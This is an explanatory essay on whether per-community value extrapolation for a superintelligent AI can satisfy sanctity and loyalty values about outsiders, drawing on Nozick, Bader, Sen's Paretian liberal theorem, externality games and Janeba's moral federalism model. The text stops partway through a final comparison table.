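# Sanctity and loyalty values about outsiders, and whether AI can satisfy them community by community

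## Separate value extrapolation for each community, and values about outsiders

Value extrapolation means working out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. Since the early 2000s, AI safety researchers have discussed it as a possible goal for an AI system far more capable than any human. Such a system would act on people's extrapolated wishes instead of their literal requests. The best-known version extrapolates the wishes of all humanity together and looks for a single result. Another version extrapolates each community's wishes separately and gives each community its own share of the world to run by the resulting values. Separate extrapolation suits a world of many religions and nations, but it has difficulty with values about other people's conduct, such as rules against blasphemy, claims to holy places and the condemnation of traitors.

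*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, introduces extrapolation with an everyday example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is only lemonade. The friend predicts that the person would ask for lemonade if they knew this, and brings it.

The article extends the idea from drinks to larger wishes by imagining a person changed in three ways. The person might know more facts, as with the juice. They might have considered more arguments, so that somebody set on revenge against a rival family might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. They might also know themselves better. In the article's example, someone wants the law to ban green shoes and believes their motive is pure goodness. A printout of their emotions would show a good deal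 of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

The thirsty friend's wish is about the friend's own drink, while the campaigner's is about the shoes other people wear. In Arbital's example, the campaigner's wish disappears on reflection, so nobody has to decide what to do about it. If it had survived, the AI could have fulfilled it only by changing the behavior of people who wear green shoes.

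### One result for humanity, or one for each community

Humanity-wide extrapolation takes everyone's values, extrapolates them and acts on a single combined result. The standard example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on and leave the rest alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but tastes in pizza toppings would not converge, so the AI leaves toppings to the people who eat the pizza.

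Toppings make an easy case because each eater can choose alone. People who live together have to settle many other things jointly: whether shops open on the holy day, what schools teach, who may marry whom. Religious and national traditions give incompatible answers to these questions, and there is no guarantee that reflection would bring the answers together. Per-community extrapolation is meant for such matters. It would run roughly as follows:

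1. Somebody settles which communities exist and who belongs to each.
2. A partition divides territory, resources or decisions into shares, and one community governs each share.
3. The AI extrapolates each community's values separately.
4. The AI applies each result only within that community's share.

The main attraction of these steps is that none of them requires traditions to agree about how to live. A Catholic community doesn't have to persuade a secular one, or fear that a larger population will outweigh it in a combined result. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick developed a similar idea in *A Framework for Utopia*, the closing chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists more than thirty people, among them Moses, Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor and the Lubavitcher Rebbe, asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them, and finds the idea unbelievable.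 He proposes instead a framework of many communities that people can join, leave and shape as they like, and in which no community may force its way of life on another.

Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*, a philosopher's close study of Nozick's chapter, that two people may share all their values and still need different communities because they weigh those values differently. One would trade some prosperity for more piety, for example, and the other would not. A single social order has to pick one balance, but separate communities can each have their own.

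Designers who extrapolate each community's values separately also have to decide whom its members interact with during the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to model people as they would be after growing up "farther together", since people form their values partly by dealing with others. "Together" includes everyone when the procedure covers all of humanity. For a single community, designers could model members who talk only to one another or members who also talk with their neighbours, and the two procedures might produce different values about those neighbours.

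Deciding who belongs to a community is not neutral either. Nozick's communities consist of people who chose to join or stay, but most actual religions and nations consist largely of people born into them, including some who dissent, some who would leave if they could, and some whom other members no longer recognise. Counting a dissenter as a member shifts the extrapolated values a little in the dissenter's direction, but if the AI leaves the dissenter out, it has already taken a side in the community's dispute over who its members are.

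### Sanctity, loyalty and the effects of other people's choices

The terms sanctity and loyalty come from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. The theory holds that people's moral reactions rest on several partly separate intuitive systems, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that cultures and individuals differ in how much weight they give to each. A sanctity value treats some things, places, bodies or acts as holy or pure and others as defiling. The theory links it to disgust and the avoidance of contamination, though it has come to cover scripture, graves, food and sex. A loyalty value requires standing by one's group and condemns betraying it, which the theory links to the advantages of belonging to a group that holds together against rivals. Neither definition specifies whose conduct the value covers,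 so a purity rule may bind only the faithful or condemn the same act in everyone.

That question of coverage decides whether a partition can work. An outsider-regarding value is one whose fulfilment depends partly on what people outside the community do. When outsiders act against such a value, they impose an externality, an effect of one party's choice on another party that had no say in it, such as smoke drifting over a fence. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* discusses how property rights deal with harmful externalities by making the person who causes the effect pay the owner for what it does to the property. That solution assumes that there are boundaries and that something crosses them. Here the term also includes the frustration of a value. If one community regards an act as desecration and a distant community performs it, the first bears an externality even though no smoke, sound or person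 has crossed a border.

Three further terms describe what an AI or a government might do about an externality that the partition does not remove. A shared rule binds every community, whatever its own values. Pooling means deciding a matter jointly by combining the values of all communities. Humanity-wide extrapolation amounts to pooling everything, while a mixed design could pool a few questions and leave the others to the shares. An override is an act against one community's value in order to respect another's value or freedom. Stopping the offending act overrides the community that performs it, and shielding the act from interference overrides the community that condemns it.

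### What the values require of outsiders

The values below are sorted by what would have to be true of outsiders for each value to be fulfilled. This is a working division made for this report, and it does not come from moral foundations theory or Nozick.

| Kind of concern | What it requires of outsiders | Sanctity example | Loyalty example | Remedy that could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct | Nothing | A dietary law that binds only the faithful | A duty to serve in the community's own defence | Self-government within the share |
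| Exposure | That they keep the conduct out of sight and hearing | Not having to hear blasphemy in the street | Not having to watch people burn the national flag | Distance |
| Single-object | That they give up or share one particular thing | A shrine that two faiths hold holy | A battlefield or old capital that two nations claim | Custody of the object |
| Membership | That they not draw members away, or not shelter those who go | A believer who abandons the faith and marries outside it | A soldier who defects | Rules on leaving |
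| Conduct-anywhere | That none of them ever do the act | That no one anywhere depict a certain prophet | That no one anywhere dishonour the nation's dead | None inside the partition |

A partition best serves a community's values about its own members' conduct, and it may serve them better than an ordinary state does. In *A Framework for Utopia*, Nozick accepts that a community may restrict the books its members read and the sex they have, although he would condemn a central government for imposing the same restrictions on a whole country. A community may also refuse to let members opt out of a rule while they remain members, since exemptions could change the character of the group. A people with a strict dietary law can therefore have a territory where everyone follows it. This places no burden on outsiders as long as they can live elsewhere.

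Concerns about exposure to nonconformists call for distance from them. Nozick distinguishes a nation, where a person merely knows that nonconformists exist, from a face-to-face community, where a person cannot avoid meeting them and seeing what they do. He grants that this direct contact affects how a person lives, but denies that merely knowing about nonconformists harms the person or violates any right, even if the knowledge makes the person very unhappy.

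He is much less sure about shared streets. He asks whether villagers who may ban public nudity because it offends them may also require everyone to wear a badge certifying a gift to the needy, because the sight of someone without one offends them. He says he does not know how to solve this problem. A partition partly avoids it. Each community sets the rules for its own streets, so villagers who want badges need not share streets with those who want nudity. The problem remains for broadcasts, travellers and goods that pass between shares, and for anything visible or audible across the border.

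The exposure category is less tidy than the table suggests, because some people suffer from knowing that an act occurs even if they never witness it, and knowledge crosses borders more easily than sights do. Keeping these people ignorant could relieve their distress, but whether that would give them what they want depends on the wish. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so giving him box A does not help him. Hiding a distant desecration from people who want it not to occur is like giving Fred box A sealed and making sure he never opens it. Ignorance would be enough for people who want only to be spared the distress. An extrapolation procedure has to tell these two groups apart while imagining them better informed than they are, which is awkward for any remedy that depends on their not knowing.

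When communities care about the same single object, a partition has to settle who controls it. Land generally divides well because one valley can often compensate for another, but a shrine on the spot where a holy event took place has no substitute. One community may hold the shrine and admit the other's pilgrims, the two may divide the building or the hours of the day, or a third party may keep it for both. Such arrangements work when each side wants access. They fail if each side believes the other's presence defiles the place, since then only exclusive possession would satisfy either, and both cannot have it. Loyalty claims to an ancestral capital can become irreconcilable in the same way when each nation regards any sharing of sovereignty as surrender.

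Membership concerns arise even in the most idealised version of Nozick's scheme, a thought experiment in which people create imaginary worlds and move between them. There, one association can affect another only by drawing away its members. In the actual world communities also invade, pollute and quarrel, so Nozick adds a central authority to keep the peace and enforce each person's right to leave. He then lists difficulties with that right. Someone who leaves may owe the community for an education it paid for on the understanding that they would stay, or may be abandoning a family or escaping punishment. Any rule on these matters has to bind both the community that loses the person and the one that receives them, so it is a shared rule, though a narrow one.

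Children are an even harder case. Nozick holds that they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but he recognises that their home community might think it important to keep them from knowing about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Distance doesn't protect the parents, because just hearing about the other community can be enough to make a child leave. Rules on leaving can settle debts, custody and the age at which a young person may choose, and many communities could accept some version of these rules. But no rule that includes a right of exit can satisfy a community which holds that nobody born into it may ever leave.

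Nothing done inside a partition can address a conduct-anywhere concern. A larger share, a higher wall or a more faithful extrapolation of the community's values affects only the territory where its members already refrain from the act. Sanctity values readily take this form, since a person who thinks an act defiles the world has no obvious reason to stop caring at a border. Loyalty values fit it less well. A duty to stand by the group would normally bind only the group, so most condemnation of treason is a membership concern. There are exceptions, such as the wish that foreigners everywhere honour the nation's dead. Nozick describes a related longing for a bond that unites all people in every aspect of their lives, with everyone engaged in a common task. Under his framework, people who feel this longing may gather whoever is willing, but they have no right to impose their unity on anyone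 else.

We cannot tell from a practice or its name which kind of concern is behind it. For example, three believers might object to blasphemy for different reasons. One does not want to hear it, and would be content if blasphemers kept to their own towns. Another wants to keep it from the children, who might come to find it funny and then leave the faith. That concern is partly about exposure and partly about membership, so the remedy has to cover schools, screens and the terms on which young people may leave. A third wants it never to happen, because it insults God even if no believer hears it. All three would probably vote for the same law and recite the same commandment. To tell them apart, we would have to ask about cases that do not normally arise. We could ask whether it would matter if someone blasphemed alone in a sealed room on the far side of the world and no one ever found out.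 We could also ask whether it would matter less if the speaker had never belonged to the faith.

Many believers would say they hold all of these wishes at once. A partition that removed the insults from their streets and schools could be a real improvement for them, but it would not resolve their deepest objection.

### Which utopians can live in separate communities

*A Framework for Utopia* contains an earlier attempt to say who could accept such an arrangement. Nozick sorts utopians, people with a vision of the ideal community, by how they want that vision to spread. An existential utopian hopes that a community of the favoured kind will exist and prove viable, so that those who wish to can live in it. A missionary utopian hopes that everyone will come to live that way, but only through persuasion. An imperialistic utopian is willing to force everyone to live that way.

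Existential utopians can wholeheartedly support a framework of separate communities. Missionaries can support it too, because they think people must adhere voluntarily, though they see no special merit in the variety of life it permits. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick comments that no arrangement can please everyone when some people "will be dissatisfied unless not everybody is satisfied". In a footnote, he sketches the reasoning that would make the imperialists' position permanent: their pattern is best for everyone, but corrupt people would never choose it, and people as they are have no way to become uncorrupted, so somebody must impose it forever.

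Bader corrects a common misreading of this passage by pointing out that the framework bars imperialistic behaviour but allows imperialist communities. People with imperial ambitions may found a community and govern it by their own principles, provided that they do not act on those ambitions. They may even be living in the best community they can imagine, in the sense that there is no other they would rather join. But they would still prefer their community to be in a world where everybody followed its principles. Per-community extrapolation, applied strictly within each share, acts only on their preferences about which community to belong to.

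Bader's reason for stopping there is that utopia can be the best arrangement for each person only if the wishes that count toward it can all be satisfied together, whatever people happen to want. People's wishes about their own community meet this condition, but wishes about other communities, or about the framework that governs them all, do not, because satisfying one person's wish of this sort can rule out satisfying another's. He concludes that the framework can exclude imperialistic behaviour without any moral premise about rights, and so rejects the criticism that Nozick had to assume one without saying so.

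The argument depends heavily on the phrase "whatever people happen to want". A wish about outsiders can come true by luck. If a faith forbids everyone to make a certain image, and nobody outside it has any interest in making one, the wish is fulfilled and the partition holds. Bader shows that no framework can guarantee this in advance. His division into self-regarding and other-regarding wishes is also too coarse for sanctity and loyalty values. The wish not to see an act on one's own streets refers to other people, but all communities can have such a wish granted together if they are far enough apart. Distance does not satisfy the wish that the act never happen anywhere.

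Nozick's three types do not match the kinds of concern either, since they differ in the means they will use as well as in how far their hopes extend. A missionary and an imperialist may share the same conduct-anywhere concern, but the missionary will live peaceably in a partition and send preachers across the border, while the imperialist will send soldiers if nobody stops them. Bader notes that the missionary is not fully satisfied either, and would rather live in a world where everyone had been converted. A preacher who succeeds also draws people out of the community next door, which may regard the loss of a member as a grave wrong.

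So a partition could fully meet the hopes of only existential utopians. Even then, enough members must stay for their community to survive, and they must not claim a place that others also claim.

### Communities A and B

In a simple version of the hard case, community A holds that no one, inside A or outside it, may depict its prophet, and community B makes such images in its own territory. Suppose B has no wish to offend A, none of the images reach A, the two communities claim no common place or relic, and nobody moves between them. Suppose also that the AI has carefully extrapolated both sets of values, and that A still condemns the images and B still wants to make them.

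The partition then works perfectly, giving A a share with no images and B a share with as many as it likes. Yet A's value remains unfulfilled, because it was always about the images in B. The other kinds of concern arise only if one of the suppositions fails. If B's broadcasts cross the border, A has an exposure complaint, which a filter might resolve. If an old manuscript with the prophet's portrait turns up and both communities claim it, A to seal it away and B to display it, they need to agree on custody. If the best painter in B grew up in A and left at twenty, A has a membership complaint about the terms of departure.

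Under these suppositions, the remaining choices lie outside the partition. A shared rule could forbid the images everywhere, which would override B. The two communities could decide this one question by their combined values and accept the result. They could bargain, if A has something B would take in return for giving up the images and A's members can bring themselves to offer it. The size of each side's gain and loss would then matter a great deal. Or the AI could protect B and leave A's wish unmet.

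Leaving the wish unmet lets each community follow its own values at home, but it is not fully neutral. It relies on a shared rule that no community may enforce its values in another's territory, and A's values do not contain that rule. Bader quotes Fowler's objection to Nozick that, in the eyes of the communities, the minimal state "is forcing its ideals on them". Bader accepts this but replies that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one.

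## Formal results on when separate decisions can satisfy everyone

Economists have worked on the problem of A and B since 1970, usually with two people instead of two communities. This work belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

In the simplest case, each community cares only about the law in its own territory. A chooses from one list of possible laws and B chooses from another, so an outcome is a pair with one law from each list. Mathematicians call the set of all such pairs a product set. If each community picks the law it likes best, no other outcome could please either of them more. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that there is no other possible outcome that everybody would prefer.

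This argument assumes that every pair of choices is possible and that neither community minds what the other chooses. The economist Peter Hammond found that both assumptions are nearly always necessary. In the abstract of *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights* (University of Warwick), he writes that a society can generally respect everyone's rights if the rights cover independent parts of the outcome and each person is indifferent to how others use theirs, and that these conditions are necessary except in rare special cases. He adds that group rights can also work if they apply to the independent parts that belong to the group's own members.

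A dietary law that binds only the faithful meets the assumptions of independence and indifference. A disputed shrine violates independence, because communities A and B cannot both have sole possession. If A wants outsiders never to depict a prophet, the two communities' choices remain independent, but A is no longer indifferent to what B chooses.

### Sen's theorem on the Paretian liberal

The economist Amartya Sen showed how much trouble a lack of indifference can cause. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that take everyone's preferences and produce a ranking for society. The options in the ranking are whole states of society, each a complete description that includes every individual's position. He asked for four things:

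- The rule works for any preferences people might have, as long as each person's ranking is complete and consistent. (Unrestricted domain)
- If everyone prefers one state to another, society ranks it higher. (The weak Pareto principle)
- At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states, so that society ranks that pair as they do. (Minimal liberalism)
- The social ranking contains no cycle, in which one state beats another, which beats a third, and so on back to the start.

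Sen proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more states. His liberalism condition is very weak, since it requires only that two people each control one pair of states.

His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd become even more depraved. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than have it go unread. The cycle arises in three steps:

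1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own affair. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's own affair. He prefers not to, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

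Every state is now ranked below another. If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude read it.

This result requires each man to care about what the other reads. If Lewd cared only about his own reading, he would not prefer Prude reading the book to reading it himself, and step 3 would fail. Step 3 would also fail if Prude did not mind what Lewd read. In the terms used here, Prude has a small-scale conduct-anywhere concern, because he does not want Lewd to read the book even in another town.

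The result applies to groups as well as individuals. The argument above assumes only that Prude has a consistent ranking and a matter of his own to decide, and a community can have both. But disagreement within a community can prevent the cycle. Suppose the Pareto principle applies to all individuals in A and B, and one artist in A wants B to go on making images. The two populations then no longer unanimously want to end the images, so the cycle cannot form. If an AI first reduces each community to one extrapolated ranking, the artist's preference no longer counts separately and the cycle returns.

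Many of Sen's critics accepted his proof but objected to his definition of a right. Sen noted in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply* that Hillinger and Lapham did so soon after his paper appeared. Others, including Nozick, argued that a right lets a person choose an action but not dictate how society ranks whole states of the world. Piggins and Salerno (2016) call this the game-form approach in *Sen cycles and externalities*. Under it, people act as they are entitled to, and their actions determine the outcome. This approach suits a partition well, because communities would pass laws without ranking states of the world for everyone else. But the conflict persists under "virtually every plausible concept of individual rights", according to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, whom Saari and Petron (2006) quote in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*.

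### A and B as a game

A small game shows the conflict without any social ranking. Community B makes images of A's prophet, as before. Suppose B also has a grievance, because it holds cattle sacred and A sacrifices cattle at its yearly feast. Each community gains 1 from its own practice and loses 2 from the other's, whether or not it sees the practice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

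| | B makes images | B makes no images |
|---|---|---|
| A sacrifices cattle | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| A sacrifices no cattle | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by sacrificing cattle, whatever B does, and B gets 1 more by making images, whatever A does. If each decides its own affairs, both go ahead and each ends up with −1, whereas each would have got 0 if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Saari and Petron credit Fine with showing in 1975 that the story of Prude and Lewd has the same structure.

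The table also contains Sen's cycle. A prefers the cell where both communities follow their practices to the one where A gives up its sacrifice and B continues, and that choice belongs to A. B prefers the cell where only B follows its practice to the one where neither community does, and that choice belongs to B. Both communities prefer the cell where neither does to the one where both do, which completes the cycle.

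The conflict depends on how much each community minds the other's practice. If each gained 3 from its own practice and still lost 2 from the other's, separate choice would give each 1, and mutual abstention would give each 0. Neither would agree to give up its practice in exchange for the other doing the same, so separate choice would be efficient. But each would believe the other was committing a serious wrong.

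The one-sided case matters more for a partition. One example keeps the original numbers, except that B does not mind the cattle sacrifice.

| | B makes images | B makes no images |
|---|---|---|
| A sacrifices cattle | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| A sacrifices no cattle | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Separate choice leads to the top left cell again. A would do better in either cell of the right-hand column, but B would drop from 1 to 0, so no other cell is better for both, and the partition is now efficient. A still gets −1, for the same reason as in the mutual game, and its value is just as unmet. But B no longer has a complaint, so A cannot offer to give up its sacrifice in return, though it might be able to compensate B in some other way.

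An efficient partition therefore need not be satisfying. Efficiency only rules out missing an improvement that everyone would welcome. When one community wants an act to stop everywhere and another wants to perform it, stopping the act is an improvement only for the first. Adding the two payoffs in each cell would favour stopping B, since the best total is 1 without images and 0 with them, but this is a form of pooling and requires a common scale for A's horror and B's enjoyment. Judging efficiency requires no such scale, because each community's payoffs are compared only with its own other payoffs.

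### When offence forms a cycle

With many communities, whether everyone could gain from a common change depends on who minds whose conduct. In *Sen's Theorem and Externalities*, Campbell and Kelly (1997) studied outcomes that are combinations of separate choices, as in a partition. They found that for such outcomes, the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle depends on a special cycle of externalities. The conflict disappears if the people can be numbered so that each is indifferent to what everyone with a higher number does.

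Suppose there are three communities with the same payoffs as before, 1 for the community's own practice and −2 for a practice it condemns. A condemns B's practice, B condemns C's, and C condemns nobody's. The communities can be put in order, so there is no conflict. C already has its favourite outcome, a payoff of 1, so no change could make all three better off. The partition therefore passes the test of efficiency, even though A and B each have a payoff of −1 and an unmet value.

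Now suppose that C condemns A's practice. A then objects to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ordering works. Each community gets −1 if all three continue and 0 if all three stop. This common gain would be easy to miss, because no two of the communities offend each other. If A asks B to stop, B has no reason to agree, since A's conduct doesn't trouble B. Only an agreement among all three would help. An AI that handled disputes pair by pair would find that only one side in each pair had a complaint, so it would have no exchange to propose.

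Mutual offence between two communities, the shortest possible circle, probably describes some religious rivalries. But a community with strict rules often lives beside one that is largely indifferent to it. The Pareto principle does not help the strict community in that case, because the indifferent one has no reason to want a change.

Rights can also conflict when nobody appeals to unanimity. Saari and Petron give an example in the form of a game with no stable pair of choices. Festival calendars could produce such a game. Suppose A wants its feast to fall on the same day as B's, as a sign of common origin, and B wants its feast on a different day, as a sign of separation. Each chooses its own date from the same two days. Whenever the feasts coincide, B wants to move its own, and whenever they differ, A wants to move to match. So although each community has the right to set its own date,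 no pair of dates is stable.

### How strongly someone must object

Saari and Petron study the people who suffer from what others choose, whereas most discussion of Sen's theorem concerns the person whose right is in danger. In their definition, when someone exercises a right to choose between two states, another person who prefers the rejected state suffers a negative externality. The externality is strong if that other person ranks at least one further state between the two, and weak if they rank none between them.

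Prude and Lewd each suffer a strong one. Lewd chooses to read the book, but Prude would most like nobody to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Prude chooses not to read it, but Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

Saari and Petron proved that this result is not peculiar to the story. Their proof starts by giving both men the same circular preferences: Lewd reading over nobody reading, nobody reading over Prude reading, and Prude reading over Lewd reading. Because the men agree on every pair, a rule that respects unanimity would reproduce the circle. But Lewd alone decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so Prude's preference on that pair can be reversed without changing the result. Prude then has the same ranking as in Sen's story. Reversing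 Lewd's preference on the pair that Prude decides gives Lewd his ranking from the story too. The rule uses the same information in both cases, so it cannot distinguish two people with consistent preferences from two people with circular ones.

The same reasoning explains why the externalities are strong. If two states are neighbours in a consistent ranking, swapping them leaves the ranking consistent. So if reversing a pair turns a circular ranking into a consistent one, another state must rank between the two. Saari and Petron conclude that Sen's cycles describe a dysfunctional society, in which everyone suffers badly from somebody else's choice.

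Piggins and Salerno corrected this result in two ways. First, it holds for people who are decisive over some pair in the cycle, but others may suffer only weak externalities. An example is a third man who ranks Prude reading the book first, nobody reading it second, and Lewd reading it last. Second, the result requires that nobody be indifferent between any two states. They construct a cycle with four people and five states in which some people are indifferent between some of the states and nobody suffers a strong externality. In their general theorem, every decisive person in a cycle suffers at least one strong negative externality or at least two weak ones.

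Indifference matters here because communities often don't care about much of what outsiders do. A may condemn images of its prophet but have no view on how B taxes its citizens. The correction also undermines a simple remedy, as the next part explains.

In the game between A and B, B's choice imposes a strong externality on A when A would give up its own practice to be rid of B's. If A loses 2 from the images and gains 1 from its sacrifice, A prefers a world without either practice to a world with both. In A's ranking, the world with neither practice then falls between B's stopping and B's continuing, so the externality is strong. If A gains 3 from its sacrifice, no state falls between them and the externality is weak.

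### Proposed escapes and what they would do to A's value

Saari and Petron propose limiting the right itself, so that a person is decisive over a pair of options only if the choice imposes no strong negative externality on anyone else. They prove that rights limited this way, combined with the Pareto principle, produce no cycles. They compare the limit to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only after someone complains. Because complaining takes some effort, a complaint is a rough sign of how much the noise matters to the person making it.

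This limit would help A considerably. In the game where each side loses 2, neither community could insist on its practice. In the one-sided game, A would keep its sacrifice because nobody minds it, but B would lose the right to decide alone about images, even though that game has no cycle to prevent. The theorem does not determine who would then decide about the images, so some other procedure would still have to choose between the two communities.

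Counting places also makes the limit depend on how finely someone describes the options. Suppose A minds the images less than it values its sacrifice, so the externality is weak. Suppose also that the description of each state now includes the colour of A's road signs, and that A would accept ugly signs to be rid of the images. A then ranks a state with no images and ugly signs between the two states B is choosing between, and the externality becomes strong. Any objection that outweighs some trivial matter could become strong in this way.

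The limit does not remove the cycle that Piggins and Salerno constructed, because nobody in it suffers a strong externality and every right therefore stays in place. Their results imply that a stricter limit would work, because everyone in such a cycle suffers at least a weak negative externality. B could then decide alone only where nobody preferred a different choice. A single outsider who slightly disliked B's school uniforms could take that choice away from B, so little of the partition would remain.

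Blau addressed the problem in 1975 using meddlesome preferences, in which a person cares more about someone else's choice than about their own. Prude and Lewd are both meddlesome in this sense, and so are A and B when each loses 2 from the other's practice and gains 1 from its own. *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, which offers its own solution to Sen's problem, groups Blau's proposal with Gibbard's because both weaken the notion of a right until it fits the Pareto principle. If the unanimous preference for mutual abstention overrides rights when both sides are meddlesome, B gives up its practice, as A wanted, but A must give up its own too.

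Discounting the meddlesome preferences has the opposite effect on A. Without A's wish about the images and B's wish about the cattle, each community prefers the world in which it follows its own practice, so no unanimous preference conflicts with their rights, and both practices continue. The formal conflict disappears because the calculation now omits the value that A wanted satisfied. In the one-sided game, B makes images as before, but A's loss is no longer recorded. Whether that exclusion is fair is a moral question.

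Gibbard's 1974 solution keeps rights in place but lets people waive them. Karni describes it in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* as giving each person an alienable right over the states assigned to them. Waiving the right makes sense when using it would lead to something worse. Prude has the right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading the book himself.

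In the mutual game, A can reason in the same way. If it insists on its sacrifice, B will insist on its images, and A will end up with −1 instead of 0. Both communities therefore have a reason to waive their rights, and A gets what it wants without anyone imposing a rule. This solution assumes A believes it is free to give up its sacrifice. If A's members believe they owe the sacrifice to God, they may refuse to give it up even for a result they prefer. In the one-sided game, only B's waiver would help A, and B has no reason to give one because nothing A does would hurt B.

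Saari and Petron also look for a remedy without formal law. If the same choices recur indefinitely, each side can cooperate at first and then copy what the other did last time, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. In the mutual game, a community that breaks the truce gains 1 that year but, if it continues its practice, loses 1 in every later year compared with mutual abstention. Breaking the truce is not worthwhile for a community that values each year at least half as much as the one before. Saari and Petron prove that such retaliation is always possible within a Sen cycle, because every decisive person who harms someone can also be harmed.

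Retaliation is less useful outside such a cycle. In the one-sided game, B is immune to it. Saari and Petron describe smokers in 1980s restaurants as similarly safe from sanctions until non-smokers gained power. In the circle of three communities, A cannot punish B, because B minds only what C does. C could defend A only by resuming a practice that B condemns, although B had done nothing to C.

Another approach is to restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, a paper on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, lists such restrictions among the standard ways to avoid Sen's result. Sen himself suggested, in a passage that Saari and Petron quote, that liberty may ultimately depend on "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choice". If A's members came to regard the images as B's own business,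 the game would become the simple case in which each community cares only about its share. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, calls it utopian to expect persuasion to achieve this, since many social conflicts exist because some people want to do what others consider bad. Persuasion would also remove A's value rather than satisfy it.

All of these calculations include very few parties, while A's wish covers everyone. In another abstract in the University of Warwick collection, Hammond distinguishes local externalities from widespread ones. A few parties can resolve a local externality by exchanging rights, but in a very large society, no small group can make any difference to a widespread one. If a thousand communities make images and B agrees to stop, the other 999 still make them, and A's wish that nobody ever make one is no closer to coming true. Hammond adds that voluntary exchange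 can make a widespread externality worse. For example, if every community had a fixed allowance of images to make, those with no interest in images would leave theirs unused. If they could trade their allowances to communities that wanted to make more, more images would be made.

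## A voting model of local rules and distress at conduct elsewhere

In the games between A and B, each community is a fixed group that decides its own practice. In many countries, however, people can also move to a region whose laws suit them, and they vote on both regional and national laws. The economics paper *Moral Federalism* (Janeba, 2004) models both moving and voting to study disputes such as those over abortion, gay marriage and assisted suicide. Some people in the model have a conduct-anywhere concern, and the model makes it possible to calculate how much worse off separate rules leave them.

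### Three groups and their losses

The country has two regions, and everyone may live in either. Janeba calls them A and B, but they are regions 1 and 2 here to avoid confusion with the two communities. Each region has a rule about one kind of conduct, and λ is how permissive that rule is, from 0 (a complete ban) to 1 (no restriction). For assisted suicide, a value in between would mean the law allows it but makes it hard to obtain.

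The population consists of three groups. Janeba works only with symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative.

| Group | Number of people | What they do | Rule they want everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | C = 60 | Abstain, whatever the rule | λ = 0 |
| Liberals | L = 30 | Go as far as the rule allows | λ = 1 |
| Libertarians | T = 10 | Abstain, whatever the rule | λ = 1 |

The names refer only to people's views on the law in question. Janeba points out that on gun control and the death penalty, the political left wants the restriction.

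Each person's utility falls by the amount of their loss. If L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of liberals living in regions 1 and 2, the losses are as follows:

- A conservative loses γ(L₁λ₁ + L₂λ₂). Here γ is the distress that one liberal's fully permissive act causes one conservative.
- A liberal in region 1 loses [α + β(L₁ − 1)](1 − λ₁) + βL₂(1 − λ₂). Here α is the liberal's loss from a ban on their own conduct, and β is the smaller or equal loss from a ban on another liberal's. For a liberal in region 2, the subscripts change places.
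- A libertarian loses δ[L₁(1 − λ₁) + L₂(1 − λ₂)]. Here δ is the libertarian's loss for each liberal under a ban.

In the example, γ = 1, α = 20, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.5. A liberal therefore cares 20 times as much about their own freedom to act as a conservative cares about that liberal's act.

Liberals and libertarians also have a kind of outsider-regarding value, since a ban in the other region upsets them if liberals live there. But they don't mind if conservatives abstain. The conflict therefore resembles the one-sided game between A and B.

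### National, local and mixed rules

Under a single national rule, the whole population votes and the majority wins. The 60 conservatives impose a ban and lose nothing. Each liberal loses 20 for being restricted and 0.5 for each of the other 29 restricted liberals, or 34.5 in total. Each libertarian loses 0.5 for each of the 30 restricted liberals, or 15. If liberals and libertarians had the majority, they would permit the conduct everywhere, and only conservatives would lose.

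Under local rules, people choose where to live and each region votes separately. In one stable outcome, all the conservatives live in region 1, which bans the conduct, and everyone else lives in region 2, which permits it. No liberal wants to move to region 1 and face the ban. Liberals and libertarians lose nothing, but each conservative loses 1 for every one of the 30 liberals in region 2.

Janeba's mixed system adds a national limit on how permissive a region may be. The limit is a weighted average of what the national majority wants and what the two regions would choose on average without a limit. The weights represent the bargaining strength of different legislative chambers, such as the US House of Representatives and Senate. The national majority wants 0 and the regions' average is ½, so equal weights give a limit of ¼. Region 1 keeps its ban, and region 2 can set λ no higher than ¼.

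| Loss | National ban | Local rules, groups living apart | Local rules under a limit of ¼ |
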